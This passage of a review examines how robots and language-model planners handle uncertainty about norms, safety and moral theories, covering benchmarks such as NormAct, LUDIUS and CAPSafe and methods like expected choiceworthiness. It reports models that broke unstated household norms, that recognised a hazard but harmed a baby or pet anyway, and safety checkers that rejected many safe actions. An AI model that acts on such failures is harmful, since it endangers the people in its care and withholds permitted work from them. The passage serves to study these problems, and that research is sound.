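Ravichandran and colleagues tested CLUE on 15 tasks with a four-legged Spot robot in two indoor settings and one outdoor setting. GPT-5.1 served as both the language model and the vision-language model. They compared CLUE with an oracle, the same robot given step-by-step instructions for each task, and with a planner that used the same map but made its whole plan without feedback.

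| Type of task | Example | CLUE | Planner without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar objects apart | Find a bag of a particular brand | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Working out what would serve a purpose | Find something to transport equipment, with a perch for a laptop | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Dealing with hidden objects | Find the hazardous barrel | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All tasks | | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

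The oracle completed 14 of the 15 tasks, CLUE completed 13, and the planner without feedback completed 3. Each task was run only once, so the one-task gap between CLUE and the oracle could be luck, but the gap between CLUE and the planner without feedback is much less likely to be. That planner usually went to the first match on the map and stopped there, even when the match was wrong. Checking made CLUE slower, at an average of 223 seconds per task, compared with 175 for the oracle and 115 for the planner without feedback.

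A further comparison supports the view that relevance is the main problem. Another system used a vision-language model to describe everything in the laboratory before it knew the task, and then searched the descriptions. It completed two of nine tasks, while CLUE completed seven. The descriptions were generally accurate enough but often left out the detail a task required.

CLUE assumes that a camera can reveal whatever the robot needs to know once the robot has moved to the right place and cleared any obstacles. This works for a label under a tarp, but no camera angle will show that a household leaves medicine on the table as a reminder. CLUE also investigates only the uncertainties that the language model identifies. When someone asked for something to carry a robot outside, it suggested a packing box instead of a cart.

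### Pepper's yes/no questions

If a robot can't learn a norm from its camera, it can ask about the norm and record how sure it is of the answer. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) did this with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two of each of five kinds. In each place, Pepper tried to recognise the kind of place it was in, then asked up to three yes/no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as talk quietly or take pictures.

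Pepper stored each norm as an interval from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of representing evidence that separates a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. The lower number is how strongly the evidence supports "this is permitted", and the upper number is how far the evidence leaves that possibility open. With no evidence, the interval is [0, 1]. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either that there is no evidence or that people are evenly split, but an interval can distinguish the two.

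| Permitted? | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Be quiet | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] |

The first answer set the interval to [1, 1] for yes or [0, 0] for no. In the first library, the answer about talking quietly was no, so the interval was [0, 0]. In the second library, the answer was yes, so Pepper widened the interval to [0, 0.5]. Pepper also learned that it could take pictures in a kitchen but not in a bathroom.

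These intervals make Pepper look much surer than it should be. It could ask at most 30 questions, and it learned 24 norms. Six of those have mixed intervals, which need at least two answers each, so the other 18, which have complete certainty, must rest on one answer each. Every time Pepper asked about a norm again in another room of the same kind, it got a different answer. Starting from [0, 1] and narrowing the interval as answers came in would have represented its knowledge better. The order of the answers also seems to matter, since one yes and one no about talking quietly produced [0, 0.5] in libraries but [0.5, 1] in kitchens.

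Pepper correctly identified the kind of place, or recognised that it was new, in eight of the ten places. A mistake at this stage would lead it to apply the wrong room's norms. The experimenter supplied all the answers, and Ayub and Wagner left it to future work to have the robot act on what it had learned.

Other researchers predict how appropriate an action is from people's ratings. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) trained a Bayesian neural network on ratings of robot actions in simulated homes. Such a network learns a range of plausible values for each of its weights, so its predictions come with an estimate of uncertainty. *GRACE* (2024) combined a language model with people's explanations of their ratings and predicted appropriateness better than the baselines. *StARS* (2026) tailors predictions to individuals, which matters because differences between raters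 can look like randomness. For example, if one resident hates vacuuming during a film and the other doesn't care, the robot mainly needs to know who is watching.

### Norms that nobody mentions

People seldom tell a robot which norms apply, so *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planners follow them unprompted. In each of the benchmark's 550 simulated scenes, the robot can reach an ordinary goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way. The picture contains evidence for the norm, but the instruction doesn't mention it. In one scene, the robot can cross the road at the crosswalk or somewhere else. Other scenes involve queues, private rooms, other people's belongings and giving priority to an elderly person.

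The researchers ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene three times, once with no cue, once with a broad cue such as "traffic rules", and once with the specific rule. These are the averages for the three planners.

| | Reached the goal and followed the norm | Followed the norm | Failed because it missed the norm | Failed by trading goal against norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 20.3% | 24.7% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
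| Broad cue | 34.5% | 43.9% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Specific cue | 50.6% | 63.8% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

With no cue, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. In nearly half of all trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm. They did worst on norms about cleaning up afterwards. In the scenes with used dishes, they achieved the stated goal about 65% of the time but never washed the dishes. In the scenes with private rooms, a specific cue raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3%.

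The broad cue improved results without stating the rule, which suggests that the planners already knew many of the norms but failed to think of them. With specific cues, planners missed the norm less often, but they more often gave up the goal to follow the norm or broke the norm to reach the goal.

Zhao and colleagues then tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro alone.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
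|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000 | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A cue written by a small model trained for the purpose | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| A person's description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Describing the scene helped almost as much as stating the rule, while retrieving general norms hardly helped at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planners have more trouble spotting the relevant evidence than knowing the norms. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the people who wrote the descriptions had already selected the objects that mattered for the task, which is the hardest part of the problem. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so retrieval may have failed for reasons unrelated to the planner. The small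 model is better evidence, because it identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes from the picture and the goal, without a person's help.

### House rules that people state

Planners do much better when someone tells them the rules. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark with 750 scored episodes of simulated household life. A hundred episodes show a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and test whether the robot follows customs the household has explained to it. Another hundred test safety.

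| Model (tested in November 2026) | House rules | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% | 79% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 22% |

A model might pass the Seollal episodes because its training data covered Korean customs. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. Seven models together passed the original versions 57 times, and in 56 of those cases the same model also passed the reversed version. The models were evidently using the household's rules instead of general knowledge, which suggests that they could follow a family's unusual customs if told about them.

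The *LUDIUS* scores are higher than even the *NormAct* scores with the specific cue, but *LUDIUS* tested newer models on different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure progress. The Seollal episodes also cover only one family, and Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have a single appropriate outcome, which situations in real households often lack.

### When a norm settles what a word means

Norms can also resolve an ambiguous instruction. Someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" almost certainly wants the clean one, while someone washing up wants the dirty one. The uncertainty is semantic, but the robot needs contextual knowledge to resolve it without asking an annoying question.

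*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,000 short written scenes. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, chose the expected object in 57.0% of them from the description alone. Adding a formal list of the objects and their properties raised this only to 59.6%, but adding the relevant norms as well raised it to 99.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, the three scores were 42.6%, 51.4% and 93.6%. The added norms define the right answers, so the scores with norms mainly show that the models can apply a rule they are given.

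People didn't agree well on the answers either. The researchers first showed 120 scenes to 210 people and kept the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in these, the share of responses that picked only the expected object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. Agreement never rose above 0.22 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some of these scenes, a robot could sensibly ask which object the person meant, but the test didn't allow questions.

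### Hazards that distances don't show

Engineers can often express physical safety as a set of states the robot must avoid, such as having its gripper within a few centimetres of someone's face. The common-sense constraints of semantic safety rarely fit this form. A bowl of peanuts in front of a guest has the same position whether or not the guest is allergic. A robot also can't infer from distances that an uncut blueberry is dangerous for a one-year-old, or that it shouldn't leave a blanket on a space heater.

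Sinha and colleagues place physical and semantic safety at opposite ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judging whether an action is safe depends more on context, and more time tends to pass between the mistake and the harm. A collision causes harm immediately, but a blanket left on a heater may take a while to catch fire, and by then the robot may be in another room. They consider it infeasible to list every such hazard in advance.

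*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gives an initial list of 41 household hazards, each described as a combination of an action, the objects involved and the objects' properties. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe if the burner is cold but dangerous if it is hot, and a plate can go in the microwave unless it is metal or has a metal spoon on it. The models received a complete written description of the kitchen, so they had no perceptual uncertainty.

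The study, published in October 2026, used models from 2025 or earlier. When asked about single actions, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of the unsafe ones but also rejected almost a quarter of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B had the best overall accuracy, at 92.6%. The models then had to plan whole tasks in kitchens with an average of 12 potential hazards. Gemini 3 Pro completed 35.8% of these tasks safely, and Qwen3-32B only 15.6%. These scores rose to 78.2% and 30.6% when the models were given examples of careful plans and written safety guidelines, and reviewed their own plans. The guidelines summarised the hazards in the test, and a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't necessarily have guidelines that matched its hazards so closely.

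A robot may also need to do more than refuse. In one *LUDIUS* episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. Saying no leaves the cup within the child's reach, so the robot passes only if it moves the cup away. In the most common safety failure in *LUDIUS*, the robot tried to handle an emergency beyond its abilities without calling another adult in the house.

### When a robot misses a norm without any doubt

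Some methods have a robot ask for help when its confidence is low. They work here only if missing a norm lowers the robot's confidence, and often it doesn't. Suppose the relative says "clear the table", and the planner gives 0.95 to putting the medicine in a cupboard, 0.03 to putting it on the counter and 0.02 to leaving it where it is. The entropy is only about a third of a bit. Only the cupboard passes the earlier cut-off of 0.45, so the robot would put the medicine away without asking.

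Conformal prediction can't fix this without making the robot ask many more questions. If the planner had missed norms this badly in two of the nine past cases, the cut-off would rise to 0.98, and the robot would keep every option with at least 0.02 confidence. It would then ask about the medicine, but also about nearly everything else. Sinha and colleagues also doubt that uncertainty alone will reveal every dangerous situation.

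*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of the problem. In November 2026, the researchers tested twelve vision-language models in 91 simulated household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the door's way. They first asked each model whether following the instruction would be risky, then let it control a robot arm in the same scene.

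| Model (tested in November 2026) | Called the instruction risky | Refused for safety when acting | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

In 48.7% of the harmful episodes, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or identified the hazard. The models did worst at preventing poisoning, where the task was to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or within reach of a baby or a kitten. They caused harm in 61.1% of these episodes and mentioned the hazard in only 7.8%. The action itself, putting a bottle on a table, gives no sign of danger.

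Two features of the experiment make the gap between recognizing a risk and acting on it look clearer than it is. The researchers asked about risk only in dangerous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The models also wrote their thoughts after choosing their actions, and a short note may leave out something the model had taken into account. In 16.3% of the harmful episodes, the model recognized a danger but went ahead anyway. Most of Claude Fable 5.2's remaining failures were of this kind. In one, it took care to keep the robot arm away from a baby but put medicine next to the baby.

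Asking the models to write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people, babies and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4% across all twelve. Like the broad cues in *NormAct*, the reminder applied whether or not the model was uncertain. A separate safety model can also check every action, however confident the planner is, but it may flag too many safe actions as unsafe. The larger version of one such model, *EMBGuard* (2026), recognised only 61.5% of safe cases as safe, though that was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 42.8%.

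Reminders and safety models can bring out knowledge that a model already has, but no model has learned in training why this household keeps its medicine on the table. Pepper had an advantage here because it asked its questions whenever it entered a new place, whether or not it was uncertain. A home robot could ask on its first day which things it should never move, though the resident might still forget to mention the medicine.

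## Moral uncertainty: how to decide when moral theories disagree

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define moral uncertainty as uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters, not descriptive ones. Their example is Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in each case but is unsure how much she owes to strangers far away, and learning more about malaria wouldn't settle that.

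Other difficulties can look like moral uncertainty. Take the resident who wants to be left alone but hasn't taken their pills. If the robot doesn't know how dangerous a missed dose is, its uncertainty is factual. If one carer is certain that the robot should knock and another is certain that it shouldn't, they disagree, but neither is uncertain. If the robot can't tell whether the resident wants to be alone, it is unsure about one person's preferences, which it could try to infer from their behaviour. The robot is morally uncertain if it knows the danger, the carers agree and the resident's wish is clear, but it still doesn't know whether privacy should outweigh a moderate risk to health.

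MacAskill and colleagues argue that when intelligent and well-informed people reject a moral view, its supporters should allow a reasonable chance that those people are right. They also cite research on overconfidence, in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, concludes that designers should make machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality". Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, summarise two of Bogosian's reasons: moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and a machine built on just one moral theory is unlikely to make the right decisions when opinion is split among many.

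### Weighing credence and stakes

The simplest response to moral uncertainty is to follow the theory one finds most plausible. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If they then split utilitarianism into two slightly different versions and give each 30%, they would have to follow the rival, even if both versions recommend the same action.

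This response also ignores the stakes. Suppose an action is fine according to a theory with 51% credence but gravely wrong according to one with 49%, and the alternative is at worst slightly wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think choosing the first action would be reckless.

They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness where theories can be compared. Each theory *t* gives each action *a* a score *t*(*a*), its choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the theory, *c*(*t*), and adds up the results:

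$$EC(a)=\sum_t c(t)\,t(a)$$

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room holds an unconscious patient, and another holds a large stock of insulin that will be very hard to replace during the blockade. The robot can deal with only one fire. Duty-based ethics, which judges actions by rules, requires it to go where someone is in immediate danger. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, favours saving the insulin because many diabetics may need it. The scores below are illustrative.

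| | Credence | Save the patient | Save the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based ethics | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.5 | 2 | 14 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 6 | 7 |

The robot saves the insulin, by a narrow margin.

The best action can be one that no theory ranks first. With the pills, a theory that puts health first might give 10 points to knocking, 7 to sliding a note under the door and 0 to doing nothing. A theory that puts privacy first might give the same actions 0, 7 and 10. With equal credence in both theories, the note averages 7 points and the other two actions average 5 each.

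### Adjusting credences to the context

Szabo and Modgil think the robot in the fire should give utilitarianism less weight when it evaluates the insulin. The insulin's value depends on how long the blockade will last, and a small robot with little time and computing power may forecast this badly. The robot can apply the rule about people in immediate danger without this forecast.

They represent this with a contextual feature *g*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1 for each combination of action and theory. A low number means that the theory's evaluation of that action is unreliable in the circumstances. The robot multiplies its original credence by this number and rescales the results to sum to one:

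$$c_a(t)=\frac{g(a,t)\,c(t)}{\sum_{t'}g(a,t')\,c(t')}$$

The robot therefore has a separate set of credences for each action, which Szabo and Modgil call a credence profile. In their example, *g* is 0.1 for utilitarianism's evaluation of the insulin and 1 everywhere else. If the robot starts with equal credences in the two theories, utilitarianism's weight for the insulin falls to 0.09 and that of duty-based ethics rises to 0.91. The insulin's score drops from 7 to 1.3 while the patient's stays at 6, so the robot now saves the patient. With these scores, any value of *g* below 0.75 for utilitarianism's evaluation of the insulin reverses the choice.

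Szabo and Modgil also define a more cautious adjustment, which replaces the product with the smaller of the two numbers. The insulin then scores 2.3, and the robot again saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in either of these ways, or that agents should.

Szabo and Modgil would also give rule-based theories less weight in unexpected situations. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park makes sense until an ambulance has to reach an injured person. Similarly, a rescue robot with a rule against letting people come to harm might stop someone from performing an emergency tracheostomy.

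### When every theory favours the losing action

A robot that uses separate credences for each action can choose action B even when every theory ranks action A higher.

| | Score for A | Weight for A | Score for B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Second theory | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | 2.8 | | 5 | |

B wins because the first theory, which gives high scores to both actions, has much more weight for B than for A. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to rank A above B whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their adjustments can violate the principle, whereas ordinary expected choiceworthiness can't, because it gives each theory the same weight for every action. A violation is possible whenever one theory gives B a higher score than another theory gives A, as with the scores of 9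 and 2 here.

They defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. In a case at the University of California, Berkeley, four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

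The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't show that B is the right choice. To find out whether departments treated women fairly, one would look at each department's rate instead of the overall rate. By analogy, the robot should look at each theory separately, and both theories favour A.

Szabo and Modgil have a stronger case in a variant of the fire with two kinds of utilitarianism. The first always calculates consequences, and it gives the insulin 1 point and the patient 0. The second follows a rule where it has one and otherwise calculates, and it gives the insulin 4 points and the patient 3. Both favour the insulin because of the same doubtful forecast, whereas the patient's 3 points come from a simple rule to save lives. The two theories start with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and after the adjustment the patient wins by 2.6 to 2.2.

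It is reasonable to distrust an agreement based on a shared forecast that may be wrong, but the method doesn't lower the insulin's score. The theories are equally unreliable about the insulin, so rescaling restores their original weights. The patient ranks first only because the theory with the higher scores gains weight for that action.

The method's result also depends on where each theory's scale has its zero, although a robot's choice shouldn't depend on whether its designers count gains or losses. Suppose that, in the original fire, the utilitarian scores count what burns instead of what the robot saves. Saving the patient then scores −14 and saving the insulin −2, so saving the insulin is still 12 points better on the utilitarian scale. With equal credences, saving the insulin still scores one point higher overall. With the adjusted credences, though, saving the insulin scores −0.2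 and saving the patient −2, so the robot saves the insulin after all.

A simpler solution is to treat the doubtful forecast as factual uncertainty within utilitarianism. Suppose the insulin is worth 14 points if the blockade continues and nothing if it ends. If each has a 50% chance, the insulin is worth 7 points under utilitarianism, and its expected choiceworthiness falls to 3.5. The robot then saves the patient without changing any credences, as it would whenever the chance that the blockade continues was below 86%. The robot has to estimate how reliable its forecast is, but it also needs that estimate to set *g*. This solution also satisfies the weak Pareto principle.

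### Theories without a common scale

The original result, 7 to 6 in favor of the insulin, depends on the assumption that a point means the same in both theories. Doubling the scores of duty-based ethics to 20 and 0 wouldn't change what that theory recommends, but it would change the result to 11 to 7 in favor of the patient.

Even closely related theories can be hard to compare in a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. One might try to match the two theories by how much each values giving someone nine more years of life. If the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, one prioritarian point equals nine utilitarian points for a 16-year-old but about 17 for a 64-year-old, so there is no fixed exchange rate.

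MacAskill and colleagues reply that some theories can be compared, because people have clear intuitions about how much is at stake in each. Tarsney (2017) argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that how we compare theories should depend on their content, including the reasons behind their scores. This is plausible for two theories that share most of their reasoning, but it doesn't help an engineer much with theories as different as utilitarianism and duty-based ethics.

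*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids exchange rates between theories by letting designers rank them. A higher-ranked theory takes priority over a lower-ranked one, however much is at stake according to the lower-ranked theory. If utilitarianism ranks above an absolute ban on theft, for example, an agent may steal insulin to prevent harm. If the two theories have the same rank, the agent needs another way to decide. Ranking makes sense if the designers are confident about which theory matters more, but moral uncertainty often includes doubt about the ranking itself.

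A third approach makes a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on the size of its scores. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting for theories whose scores are meaningful but have no common scale. This method rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, before weighting them by credence.

With only two options, this rescaling removes all information about the stakes. In the fire, the rescaled scores are +1 and −1 for duty-based ethics and −1 and +1 for utilitarianism. The options tie if both theories have equal credence, and otherwise the theory with more credence wins. To account for stakes, a designer has to measure the spread of each theory's scores over many decisions, so that minor choices produce small differences and grave choices produce large ones. Bogosian proposes using a representative set of actions for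 this. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose and rescaled over the available actions instead.

Their system also shows how hard it is to get good scores. They trained three language models on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they show. But the crowdworkers who wrote the utilitarian examples considered only the wellbeing of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected.

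### Experiments with voting agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tested two voting methods on software agents that learn from rewards. The agents moved around small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else.

In the first method, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a subagent, and all subagents have equal voting budgets. The subagents learn how to use their votes for or against actions, and the program multiplies the votes by the theories' credences. In the second method, variance voting, the program calculates the votes directly from the theories' scores. It measures the spread of each theory's scores over all the situations the agent meets, so the size of the stakes still affects the votes.

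With Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won in the basic trolley problem, no matter how many people were on the track, because each subagent spent its whole voting budget on its preferred action. When one budget had to cover two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the subagents saved votes in low-stakes cases, so the result depended partly on the stakes. With variance voting, the result depended on the stakes even in a single problem.

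Another test added a compromise option. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. These are the scores when five people are on the main track.

| | Utilitarianism | Duty-based ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The two theories' scores have the same spread here, so they need no rescaling, and diverting the trolley wins when the credences are equal. The agent with variance voting chose this compromise when the credences were similar. The agent with Nash voting almost never chose it, because the subagent with more credence could impose its preferred action. The Nash voting agent did compromise occasionally when the subagents had no information during training about which theory they would face.

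Variance voting failed a different test, which Nash voting passed. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" option that would harm a large number of people and scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under duty-based ethics. The agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The −300 increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores, so rescaling shrinks the difference between its scores for diverting and doing nothing. In a one-off decision with five people on the main track and one on the other, the agent normally diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the doomsday option, that threshold rises to about 89%.

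This matters for a home robot because it can nearly always do something terrible, such as leaving the gas on. Including that option in the calculation may change how the robot handles the pills. Removing options that every theory ranks last would work in the doomsday case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to more complicated cases.

The researchers don't recommend either method over the other. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that no deterministic rule can simultaneously respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid giving one voter complete control. Variance voting respects unanimity, while Nash voting seems better at ignoring irrelevant options. The experiments show how these trade-offs work in a learning agent, but the worlds were tiny and the researchers wrote the scores themselves. Scoring real actions in a home would be much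 harder.

### Theories that give no numbers

Some moral theories only rank actions. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading of Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it makes no sense to ask by how much. An agent must turn such a ranking into numbers before it can multiply them by its credence in the theory.

MacAskill and colleagues do this with the Borda rule, a voting method. If there are no ties, each theory gives an action one point for every action it ranks below it, and the agent multiplies each theory's points by its credence in that theory. In their example, a judge is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if the verdict is "innocent". A riot is much less likely if the judge orders a retrial.

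| | Credence | Guilty | Retrial | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian view | 35% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Duty-based view | 31% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.96 |

The judge should order a retrial, which every theory ranks first or second. Following only the most plausible theory would mean convicting someone who is probably innocent.

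MacAskill and colleagues also considered methods that compare actions in pairs, but rejected them because an agent that becomes more confident in a theory can then switch to an action that the theory ranks lower.

The Borda rule has a weakness too, because its result can depend on how finely the options are divided. Suppose a robot has 60% credence in a theory that favours knocking on the resident's door and 40% in one that favours leaving them alone. Knocking wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The robot's planner then splits "leave them alone" into doing so quietly and doing so while vacuuming, and both theories prefer the quiet version. If the second theory ranks knocking last, knocking now gets 1.2 points and leaving the resident alone quietly gets 1.4. A language model that writes the robot's list of options could therefore change the decision by adding a poor variant of one of them.

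### Tiny credence and huge stakes

A theory with very little credence can still decide the outcome if its scores are large enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot in a residential building. The robot can save a collapsed person it has seen in one room, or break down the door of another room where four people live. There is a 50% chance that the four are at home.

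| | Credence | Break down the door | Save the person in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Duty-based ethics | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot saves the person in view because of a theory to which it gives only 1% credence. This problem, in which a theory the robot considers very unlikely decides its action, is called fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues prove that it can happen under expected choiceworthiness however small the credence is.

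One reply is to rescale the scores with variance voting. Applying it to these two actions would let utilitarianism decide. But Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a common scale. If they do, the large numbers represent real stakes, and rescaling would hide those stakes.

They propose ignoring extreme scores instead. A trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest scores for each action, up to a chosen share of credence at each end. With a share of 10%, duty-based ethics is excluded and the robot breaks down the door. Theories can dominate a trimmed mean only if their combined credence is greater than the chosen share.

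Another option is to compare the actions' median scores, weighted by credence. Theories with a combined credence below 50% can then never dominate, but a theory with more than 50% credence always determines the choice, however much is at stake according to the others. In the earlier case, where an action was fine at 51% credence and gravely wrong at 49%, this method would again select the reckless action. Szabo and colleagues favour moderate trimming as a compromise, but don't specify how much to trim.

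MacAskill and colleagues consider theories on which some acts are infinitely wrong. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. They argue that giving this theory zero credence would be overconfident, since Doug can imagine evidence for it. But any credence above zero makes the expected choiceworthiness of lying minus infinity. If Doug also has some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, lying and not lying both have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness doesn't favor either.

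Their main reply is that factual uncertainty creates the same problem, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good afterlife would also dominate ordinary decisions. They know of no fully satisfactory solution, but a robot's designers still have to deal with the problem. In their second reply, which is more useful in practice, they suggest treating a theory with absolute prohibitions as a ranking without numbers and applying the Borda rule, so that the theory's influence stays in proportion to the credence in it.

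### Credences and public opinion

All these methods need credences, and researchers often take them from surveys. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal weight because philosophers supported them roughly equally, with 32% favouring consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), 31% duty-based ethics and 37% virtue ethics. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (*Computer Says I Don't Know*, 2021) sort a society's moral differences into a few classes and use these to represent an AI system's uncertainty. Szabo and Modgil treat a credence as a proxy for the share of people who endorse a theory.

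But the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. Suppose half the people in one town are certain the robot should knock, and the other half are certain it shouldn't. In another town, everyone is evenly torn. A survey of either town would give the robot a credence of 50%, although nobody in the first town is uncertain. A strong new argument should also change the robot's credence, but it wouldn't change the survey results if the public never heard it.

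Surveys provide some evidence, since disagreement among thoughtful people is a reason for doubt. One could also argue that a robot working for the public should reflect public opinion, whichever moral theory is true. Bogosian's concern about cooperation supports this view, because people who disagree about ethics may still accept a fair compromise.

If credences stand for groups of people, though, the calculation is meant to share influence fairly among them. Equal say then becomes easier to justify, because people, unlike theories, can be treated unfairly. Szabo and Modgil's adjustment becomes harder to justify, because when it breaks the weak Pareto principle, the robot chooses an action that every group considers worse than an available alternative.

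## Robots facing value conflicts and doubtful orders

Asking a clarifying question can itself do harm, even though it may seem like the safest response for a robot in doubt. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students, Alice and Bob, are in the room. If the robot asks which one, it implies that it would punch at least one of them. If it then refuses to punch Alice, it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

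Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, trace this problem to the order in which robots process speech. The software asks for clarification as soon as it finds a phrase that could refer to two things, and checks only later whether the order is acceptable. People usually ask only for information they need, so listeners assume the answer will affect what the robot does. KnowNo, which asks whenever it can't narrow its options to one, has no separate moral check.

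### How a question can weaken a norm

*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) reports an earlier study in which 58 people watched videos of the robot Pepper in a laboratory with two computers, one of them running an experiment. One group saw a person tell Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other saw the person tell it to knock the computer over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether to choose the one on the left or the one on the right.

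Before and after this exchange, viewers rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would find it. Both ratings rose more in the group that saw the harmful order, by about one standard deviation, a large effect. But the videos differed in both the person's order and Pepper's question, so the order alone may have changed viewers' minds. Viewers may also have decided that the computers weren't important.

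### Judging every interpretation first

The 2022 paper's remedy is to have the robot check what it may do before it asks anything:

1. List every action that the order could mean.
2. Simulate each one in a copy of the robot's model of the world. Reject it if it involves a forbidden action or result, or if the robot can't do it.
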